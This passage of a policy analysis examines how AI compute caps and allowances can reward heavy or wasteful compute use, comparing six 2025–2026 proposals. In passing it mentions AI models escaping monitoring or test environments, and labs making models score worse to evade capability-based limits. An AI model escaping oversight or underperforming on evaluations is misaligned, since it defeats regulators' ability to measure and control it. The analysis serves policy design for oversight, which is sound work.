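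Nobody knows yet whether LEAD will last ten years. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, moved to eight-year price controls in 2013 and went back to five years in the next round, after companies had earned more than expected. Forecast errors grow with the length of the period, and so does the pressure on the regulator to step in. Large language models have been sold commercially for less than ten years, so a ten-year schedule for AI would need some automatic correction for progress in algorithms.

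A regulator could also have an auditor check each lab's job logs and tell the officials who set allowances only whether the lab stayed within its limit. If those officials never learn that a lab used 70 of its 100 units, they can't take the other 30 away. American law similarly bars the Census Bureau from passing census answers to tax or immigration authorities. The protection would be imperfect, because officials can estimate a lab's use from its electricity demand and chip purchases. The arrangement would also conflict with proposals such as Dean and Larsen's, in which companies publish their totals. The logs might also reveal a dangerous experiment, so the auditor would need to be free to report the danger without reporting the lab's usage.

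Finally, the law could allow changes to a schedule only for listed reasons, such as a measured jump in algorithmic efficiency, only for future years, and only by the same percentage for every firm. A firm's record of use would then not affect the result, even if officials knew it. CMS's proposal to change running agreements retroactively would have broken the condition that changes apply only to future years. ACOs welcomed the proposal because it helped them, but a regulator with the power to change past terms could presumably also use it against a firm.

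### A regulator that only has to be fair

The American economists Baron and Besanko studied how well a regulator can do with a weaker promise. Their earlier paper, *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (1984), assumed that the regulator could commit to a policy for its whole relationship with a firm whose costs change over time. It found that the best prices then depend on an "informativeness measure", which captures how the regulator will use information from one period in later ones.

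Baron and Besanko (1987), in *Commitment and Fairness in a Dynamic Regulatory Relationship*, drop that assumption. Their regulator can't commit to future policies, so it is tempted to use whatever the firm reveals against it. They propose a bargain in which the regulator agrees to let the firm earn at least zero profit in later periods, judged by the costs it has revealed, and the firm agrees not to quit.

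The bargain works because it blocks the "take the money and run" strategy, in which a firm passes for a more efficient one, collects the premium and quits. A firm that has to stay can expect terms that fit the costs it claimed, which makes the imitation expensive. Baron and Besanko give an example in which both the firm and the regulator prefer this bargain to anything the regulator could achieve without commitment.

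Under a compute cap, fairness would mean never cutting a firm below the need it has revealed. In the 60-or-100 example, a firm that uses 60 units would always get at least 60. The regulator could easily keep that promise, because it doesn't want to go lower. But the low-need firm would still waste compute to keep the other 40 units of its allowance, which the promise doesn't cover. As in the original model, the regulator would also have to pay firms to reveal their need. A payment of just over $33 to any firm that hands back 40 units would be enough. The firm would get the money immediately, so it wouldn't have to trust the regulator about next year.

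Fairness protects the firm that paused its training run even less. Its use of 70 units this year doesn't indicate how much it will need next year, which is 100, so a floor of 70 would be too low. It needs the regulator to commit to the whole schedule.

### Tightening in an emergency

A safety regulator can't promise never to tighten allowances. If a lab discovers that its newest model can escape monitoring, the regulator may need to cut compute within days. Firms know that the regulator could also use this power to take back spare allowance and claim it was for safety, so the regulator needs a trigger that firms can't easily influence and it can't easily abuse.

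A trigger might depend on the whole industry. For example, every allowance could fall by 20% once total compute, or the best model's score on the regulator's test, passes a set threshold. No firm loses allowance because of its own usage record, and all firms keep their relative positions, so the leader has less to lose than if it alone faced a cut. But with five equal firms and a threshold on total compute, each firm bears only a fifth of the industry's loss when its own use brings the cut closer. Each therefore has a reason to rush its large training runs through before the cut. A threshold on test scores gives the leading lab a reason to score just below it, and the regulator would not see the model's real ability until the lab released it or someone talked. Firms could also agree to keep scores down, since all of them would avoid the cut.

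The trigger could instead be a safety event, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Safety events are closest to what the regulator cares about, and using more or less compute doesn't directly change whether one occurs. But this trigger gives labs a reason not to look for dangers. Suppose a voluntary test has a 30% chance of finding a danger that would reduce the lab's allowance by 50 units. A lab that runs the test then loses 15 units on average, and also has to spend staff time on it.

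A lab that has already found the danger must instead decide whether to report it. If the regulator has a one-in-five chance of uncovering a hidden finding, the lab gains by hiding it unless it would lose more than 250 units, five times the cut, if caught. That is two and a half years of a 100-unit allowance, and a government might hesitate to impose it. The regulator can raise the chance of discovery by running tests itself and protecting employees who report. It could also impose a smaller cut, or none, on a lab that reports first, much as American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. It would still have to stop the dangerous work, so a lab that reported would lose something.

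A lab has the strongest motive to hide an event if the resulting cut applies only to that lab. If the cut applies to all labs, a lab that reports an event also slows its rivals, so it loses less ground. But rivals might then press it to stay silent, and a lab that is falling behind might welcome an event and exaggerate a minor one.

A trigger that depends on a firm's own use is the easiest to check, since auditors already count that use. The regulator might tighten the terms for any firm that uses more than 80 units on capabilities research. Firms would then stop at 80, as European cement plants bunched around their thresholds, and relabel any further research or move it to an affiliate abroad. If the terms stay tighter in later years, the trigger recreates the factory's ratchet. Heavy use is also weak evidence of danger. A firm could be answering customers' questions or testing for safety,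 and a lab with a new algorithm could make a dangerous model with little compute.

Even when the trigger for an emergency cut gives firms no reason to inflate their use, the size of the cut can. Suppose firms see a 10% chance each year of an emergency in which the regulator limits everyone to 80% of their latest use. Each extra unit a firm uses today then adds 0.08 units on average to its emergency allowance. If a chip-hour is worth $1 more than it costs to run, an hour of worthless work brings an expected gain of about 7 cents if the emergency lasts a year and 14 cents if it lasts two, while the electricity costs 10 cents. Firms that expect long emergencies would therefore run worthless work on idle chips in normal years.

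Taking the 20% off each firm's scheduled allowance avoids this, but it may not slow anyone down. A firm that was using 70 of its 100 units can carry on as before with 80. To be sure of reducing actual use, the regulator would have to cut allowances further than if it relied on usage records, and the deeper cut would hurt firms that were using their full allowance.

Banked allowance creates another gap, because a firm with a large reserve can keep computing through an emergency. The regulator could cancel the reserves, but firms would then expect to lose whatever they save. If they see a 10% yearly chance of cancellation, a unit banked for a year loses a tenth of its value on top of the usual discount, so they will run more low-value jobs now. Freezing the reserves until the emergency ends would slow firms just as much, and they would lose less.

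An emergency cut also needs an end date. If the cut lapses after 90 days unless a second body confirms it, and allowances then return to the published schedule, the regulator can't easily use a safety scare to take back spare units permanently. The second body could be a court or a panel of scientists, provided it can judge the danger without seeing how much compute each firm had left over. The regulator could also shorten the cut by the time a lab has already spent paused. A lab that paused for six weeks after its own tests found a problem would then face a cut six weeks shorter than a lab that kept going until the regulator stepped in.

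## Which AI compute proposals would reward heavy use?

Six proposals from 2025 and 2026 for limiting AI compute, or what it can achieve, are specific enough to test for the ratchet effect. Only one would base a firm's next allowance directly on its own recent use.

### Free allowances in proportion to use

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a yearly limit on the power that each AI company uses for inference, which means running finished models for customers. The goals are to reduce AI companies' energy use and help smaller firms compete with large ones. The limit excludes training because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI computing would harm research. The government would give out the allowances for free, since companies might otherwise move abroad. Companies could trade their allowances or save them for later years.

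A company's allowance equals its output multiplied by a benchmark and an "assistance factor". Output is the number of operations the company uses for inference. The benchmark is a number of watts per operation, set to match efficient companies. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government could raise it for a company that runs on clean energy or lower it for one that has broken the rules. Bornstein and Bedi cite the EU's two-year average with 15% adjustments as an example of how to measure output.

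The EU's rule counts tonnes of cement or steel, but Bornstein and Bedi's counts operations, which also use up allowances. A company that gets more operations out of each watt keeps its allowance and can sell the surplus, as they intend. A company that answers the same queries with fewer operations gets a smaller allowance. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese lab DeepSeek for becoming efficient when it couldn't buy the best chips, and part of DeepSeek's success came from a design that saves operations by activating only part of the model for each query. Under their scheme, a lab that copied this design would save allowances this year but lose most of that benefit over the next two years.

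Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies run fewer operations under their scheme. In their model, a company chooses how many operations, x, to run in a year. Each extra operation improves its results by less than the last, so its loss from imperfect results is 1/xᵏ, where k sets how quickly the loss falls. Each operation costs a to run, and the right to run one trades at a price of b. Without the scheme, the company's best choice is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations. Under the scheme, each operation also uses an allowance the company could have sold for b, so a becomes a + b and the company runs fewer operations.

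The proof covers a single year and treats the allowance as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of this year's use on later allowances. Suppose k is 1, a and b are both 0.01, the discount rate is 10% and the allowance price doesn't change. With a two-year average, each unit of use earns the company half an allowance next year and another half the year after, which together are worth 0.87 allowances today. The company therefore behaves as if an allowance cost 0.0013 instead of 0.01.

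| Rule | Operations the company runs |
|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 |
| Fixed allowance | 7.07 |
| Two-year average of past use | 9.4 |
| Two-year average, with a 15% margin around a past level of 10 | 8.5 |
| Two-year average without a margin, 30% yearly chance of repeal | 8.2 |

The first two rows follow from Bornstein and Bedi's formulas. The other three extend their model, which doesn't include updating. Updating on a two-year average cancels about four fifths of the scheme's effect. The margin restores some of that effect because the company cuts its use by 15%, the most it can cut before its allowance falls.

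An efficient company has even more reason to overuse compute. If it needs only half the benchmark's watts per operation, it uses half a standard allowance on each operation and earns back 0.87. With the same running cost of 0.01, it would run 12.6 operations, more than it would with no scheme. A generous assistance factor has a similar effect. At about 1.15, even a company that only just meets the benchmark gets back the full value of the allowances it uses.

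Worthless inference would also be cheap to produce. Bornstein and Bedi cite estimates of about 0.3 watt-hours per chatbot query, so a million worthless queries would cost roughly $30 in electricity. A company could also increase use by giving its service away, and at least some people would enjoy the extra use.

These results assume that the allowance price stays at 0.01, which makes sense for one small company in a large market. If the regulator fixed the total number of allowances, updating would raise the price to about 7.6 times its old level, and companies would go back to running 7.07 operations.

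But under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, the total number of allowances is the sum of the companies' past use, adjusted by the benchmark. Suppose all companies are alike, meet the benchmark exactly and ran 10 operations each before the scheme. Each then gets allowances for 10 operations. Nobody needs to buy more, so the price falls to zero and every company keeps running 10.

The regulator can shrink the total by setting the benchmark below what the average company achieves. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall every year as companies improve, and the number of operations to fall with it. But if every company halves its watts per operation and the regulator halves the benchmark, each company still gets allowances for as many operations as before. This would cut emissions, which is one of their two goals, but not the amount of computing. The scheme would also do little for a regulator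 worried about the pace of AI, because a lab could move chips from inference to research, which has no cap.

### A cap on research as a share of compute

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company may use up to a set share of its compute for capabilities research. If the share is 15%, its limit next year is 15% of next year's compute, regardless of its past use. A lab can therefore pause a training run for safety tests and resume at full size afterwards, and it doesn't need to keep its research chips busy during the pause to protect its later limits.

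Heavy use does allow a company more research in the same period. A company may run 15 units of research for every 85 units of other compute, so each extra unit of other compute permits about 0.18 units of research. A higher cap increases this reward, so a limit of 20% for research and development, with the other 80% for customers, would raise it to 0.25. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, gives that split as an example of a policy the US could adopt now.

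This incentive depends a good deal on whether idle chips count in the total. They seem to, because the shares in Dean and Larsen's example add up to 100% only if the 7% of compute that is idle is included. Dean and Larsen use "idle" to mean switched off or not in use, which covers spare machines, machines down for repair and new racks that haven't started work.

If idle chips count toward a company's research limit, it gains no research compute by running worthless jobs on them. If they didn't count, a company with 100 units of compute, 7 of them idle, could do 13.95 units of research, and could raise that to 15 by filling the idle chips. Each extra unit of research would take about 5.7 units of worthless work. At 10 cents of electricity per chip-hour, that comes to 57 cents per extra chip-hour of research, which labs would surely pay.

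Counting idle chips creates a weaker incentive to own unneeded chips. Suppose an hour of research is worth $5 more than it costs to run. An old chip no longer worth its electricity would then still earn its owner about 88 cents for each H100-equivalent hour it could have run, just by being counted. The lab would never scrap it, and might buy other companies' old chips too. A regulator could stop counting chips that have sat idle for six months, but labs would then switch them on occasionally.

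Most of the extra compute would probably go to customers, who benefit from it. A lab that wanted more research compute could cut its prices to attract more customers. Dean and Larsen count customer traffic as capabilities work if the company later trains on it. In their example, this traffic is 2% of the total. This rule stops a lab from collecting training data and counting it as customer service.

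A share cap also allows more research as a company's compute grows. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power devoted to frontier AI models doubles every six months. If a company's total compute grew that fast, and the cap cut research from 66% of it to 15%, the company's research compute would return to its original level in about 13 months. The regulator would have to lower the cap for all companies regularly to keep research compute constant.

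The length of the period matters too. If the cap applied separately to each two-week period in Dean and Larsen's disclosures, a lab couldn't save up research compute for a large training run. A run that needed 30% of its chips for two months would have to proceed at half speed for four months. Any research share the lab didn't use would expire, but this wouldn't lower its later allowances, so it would have no reason to run worthless jobs.

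The disclosures could create a ratchet effect later, even though the cap doesn't. Dean and Larsen think the extra year their cap might provide should be used to set up a more durable policy, and the designers of that policy would have detailed records of each company's compute use. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that, two years from now, the government will give each firm a permanent yearly allowance equal to its use this year. One extra unit of use today adds 0.1 units a year, on average, to its later allowances. At a 10% discount rate, these are worth 0.91 units today, the same as under a one-year baseline. The government could prevent this by credibly promising to use a base year that ended before the disclosures began.

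### Minimums that rise with measured capability

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of compute instead of a cap: 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. To do one more unit of capabilities research, a company would have to add 14 units of compute for customers and 5 for safety research. Each additional unit of other use would therefore allow about 0.05 more units of capabilities research, less than a third of the reward under Dean and Larsen's cap.

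Companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its rivals, so it would have less reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research.

But the safety minimum requires heavy use. A lab with 100,000 chips in use would have to find safety work for 25,000 of them. If it had too few good projects, it would run oversized experiments, much as American agencies buy weak IT projects in the last week of the financial year. The AI Futures Project would let companies donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits instead, which would put at least some of the surplus to better use.

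The government would adjust the minimums as it measured how capable the models had become, which would give labs a reason to make their models look weaker. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and having AI systems review the labs' work.

Raising the safety minimum poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. The minimum would start at about 5%, and the government would raise it to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress. A lab that preferred the lower minimum would benefit if the trial went badly. It could include some capabilities work in its published safety research, though its rivals would then see the results.

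The AI Futures Project also suggests a full pause as a stopgap, in which companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers and would leave the rest idle. That rule has to exclude idle chips from the total, because otherwise a company with a single idle chip would break it. But if the 70% and 25% minimums excluded them too, companies could gain a little research compute by running work on idle chips. A regulator that moved from the pause to the minimums would therefore need to start counting idle chips in the total.

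As an alternative to minimum shares, the AI Futures Project would let labs use a model for AI research only once nine months had passed since it finished training. A lab that finished a stronger model today could use it for research nine months from now, so it would have a reason to finish training early, even if its customers didn't need the model yet. If it delayed training by six weeks to improve security, its next research model would arrive six weeks later. That would set the lab back somewhat, but it wouldn't cause a permanent loss like the one a firm suffers when its baseline falls and it can't trade allowances.

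### Permits to build chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, goes much further. It describes a future in which the US and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way). They delay it until 2040 and make AI research public. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours, the project's team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%.

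In the scenario, each country limits how much compute and how many robots it produces, and sells permits to build them. As Growiec and colleagues quote the plan, the permits go to the highest bidder and companies can trade them freely. What a company can build next year depends on what it bids, not on how hard it ran its chips this year, so heavy use earns it no extra permits. Because the permits cover building chips and not running them, a lab that leaves its chips idle during a safety pause still has them when the pause ends.

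Accounts of the plan give different growth limits, which appear to apply to different quantities. In the scenario, countries limit growth in robot and compute production to fourfold a year. 80,000 Hours describes a limit of one doubling a year, apparently in economic output, which grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Even the fourfold limit makes permits scarce. By 2032 the US cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit to build one robot costs roughly $200,000.

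The incentives depend on what the fourfold growth is measured from. If the caps grow from a fixed starting figure, a country can't influence its later caps. If each year's cap were four times what the country had built the year before, one more chip this year would allow four more next year and 16 the year after. A country that built half its quota in one year, perhaps because a safety scare had closed its factories, would have half the cap it would otherwise have had in every later year. Each country would then build to its limit every year, even if it didn't need the chips, and a plan meant to slow AI down would discourage countries from slowing down further.

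The countries would also have to agree on the starting figures, which may be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per head of population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the US would object to caps based on what each country held at the time of the agreement.

Caps based on current holdings would also prompt countries to rush to build as soon as talks looked likely. If caps grew fourfold each year, each extra unit in the starting figure would add four units to the first year's cap, 16 to the second and 64 to the third. A reference date before the talks would prevent the rush, but it would favour whichever country was further ahead on that date, and the other would resist it. Countries could therefore bargain over the date, and might build more in case a later one was chosen.

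A country might also want spare chips so that it could race ahead if the deal collapsed. Plan A is designed to reduce this motive. If the deal collapsed, the US and China could each destroy the compute that the other had built since signing it, for example with kill switches for each other's data centres. Chips built during the deal would then be worth little as insurance.

Growiec and colleagues compare the permits to a tax on compute and robots, with the proceeds going to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". They point out that companies would find this tax harder to avoid than most, because they have to buy the permit before they build anything. But the dividend might make it harder for a government to tighten the cap. In the scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, so most households would notice if permit sales brought in less money. Cutting the number of permits would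 raise their price, but the dividend would shrink unless the price rose enough to make up for the lost sales.

### Chip quotas for whole countries

The American government once issued caps fixed in advance, though for countries, not firms. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Framework, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen countries in the top tier could buy advanced chips freely. Every country in the middle tier, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", faced a cap on the number it could get, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). China and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could buy practically none.

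The government set the caps in the rule, regardless of how heavily countries used their chips. A middle-tier country therefore could not raise its cap by running its data centres harder. Like Plan A's permits, the caps limited the supply of chips and not their use, so a country kept the chips it had already bought even after a year of low use.

Data centre companies could get around the caps with special licences, but these didn't reward heavy use either. To get one, a company had to meet strict conditions, including tracking its advanced chips around the world and reporting on them regularly. Rhodium Group presents this as deliberate, because worldwide restrictions gave the Commerce Department leverage that it could trade for compliance. A compute regulator could do the same by offering a larger allowance to firms that accept closer inspection. Firms would then compete to be transparent,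 which is more useful to a regulator than heavy chip use, though small firms might struggle with the paperwork.

The government withdrew the framework in May 2025, four months after publishing it. Nobody worked under the caps for long, so this is weak evidence about how firms respond to a preset schedule, but it shows how quickly a government can abandon one. Other countries now have reason to wonder what the next quotas will depend on. A country that suspects they will start from the number of chips it already has has an incentive to buy more now, much as European companies had reason to emit more before their carbon market opened.

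### A common limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits on the models themselves, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in text it wasn't trained on. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity. Developers mostly lower perplexity in pretraining, the first stage of training.

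A limit on pre-training perplexity would be the same for everyone and would not depend on compute, so a developer could not earn a looser limit by using more compute. It also wouldn't restrict compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They expect the same kind of software overhang that Lifland expects from limits on training runs, and add that the unused methods could leak or be stolen. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers solely through post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks.

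Developers near the limit would have a reason to make their models score worse. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. They expect auditors to notice such egregious tricks. Other cases would be harder to judge, such as a company that changes how it splits text into pieces, or trains its model on something other than predicting the next word.

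Fewer labs have a reason to hide what their models can do than if a regulator tightened the terms whenever a model scored well. A lab well short of the limit can show its best results, because a good score doesn't make next year's limit stricter. Only a lab that wants to go past the limit could gain by looking worse. But there are few frontier labs, and they would be the ones close to the limit.

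If the limit were set at the best result so far, every lab would rush to finish its strongest pretraining run before the limit took effect, and the leader's run would loosen the limit for everyone. Basing the limit on a result that a lab had already published would avoid this.

Pachocki's condition for relaxing the limits gives labs that want to build stronger models a reason to understand their current ones better, which a safety regulator would want. But all labs share the same milestone, so a lab that pays for monitoring research also relaxes the limit for its rivals, and each may wait for the others to do the work. Every lab also has a reason to declare the milestone met too early. It therefore matters a lot who decides when it has been met, and Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki doesn't name anyone.

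Pachocki himself noted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, isn't tied to tests of specific dangers, and misses progress outside pretraining. He also noted that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make the comparison by testing every lab's models on the same text. They support the proposal overall but prefer other ways of pacing AI, and would like it much better if it also restricted the build-up of unused training methods.

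### The six rules compared

The rewards in the table come from applying each rule at a 10% discount rate, with steady allowance prices where firms can trade. The proposals don't include these figures.

| Proposal | What it limits | What sets the next limit | Reward for using more compute | Reason to look weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free inference allowances (January 2026) | Power used for inference | The firm's own recent use, multiplied by a benchmark | 0.87 units of future allowance per unit used, for a firm at the benchmark | No |
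| Cap on research share (November 2026) | Share of compute for capabilities research | A set share, such as 15%, of the firm's compute at the time | 0.18 units of research per extra unit of other compute, in the same period | No |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety (August 2026) | Compute left over for capabilities research | Minimums that the government adjusts to measured capability | 0.05 units of research per extra unit of other compute, in the same period | Yes |
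| Plan A permits (July 2026) | Production of new compute and robots | Auctions under a preset growth cap | None, if the cap grows from a fixed starting figure | No |
| AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025, withdrawn in May 2025) | Advanced chips a country can get | Caps written into the rule | None | No |
| Common perplexity limits (November 2026) | How well pretrained models predict text | A shared limit that stays until monitoring reaches a milestone | None | Yes, for labs near the limit |
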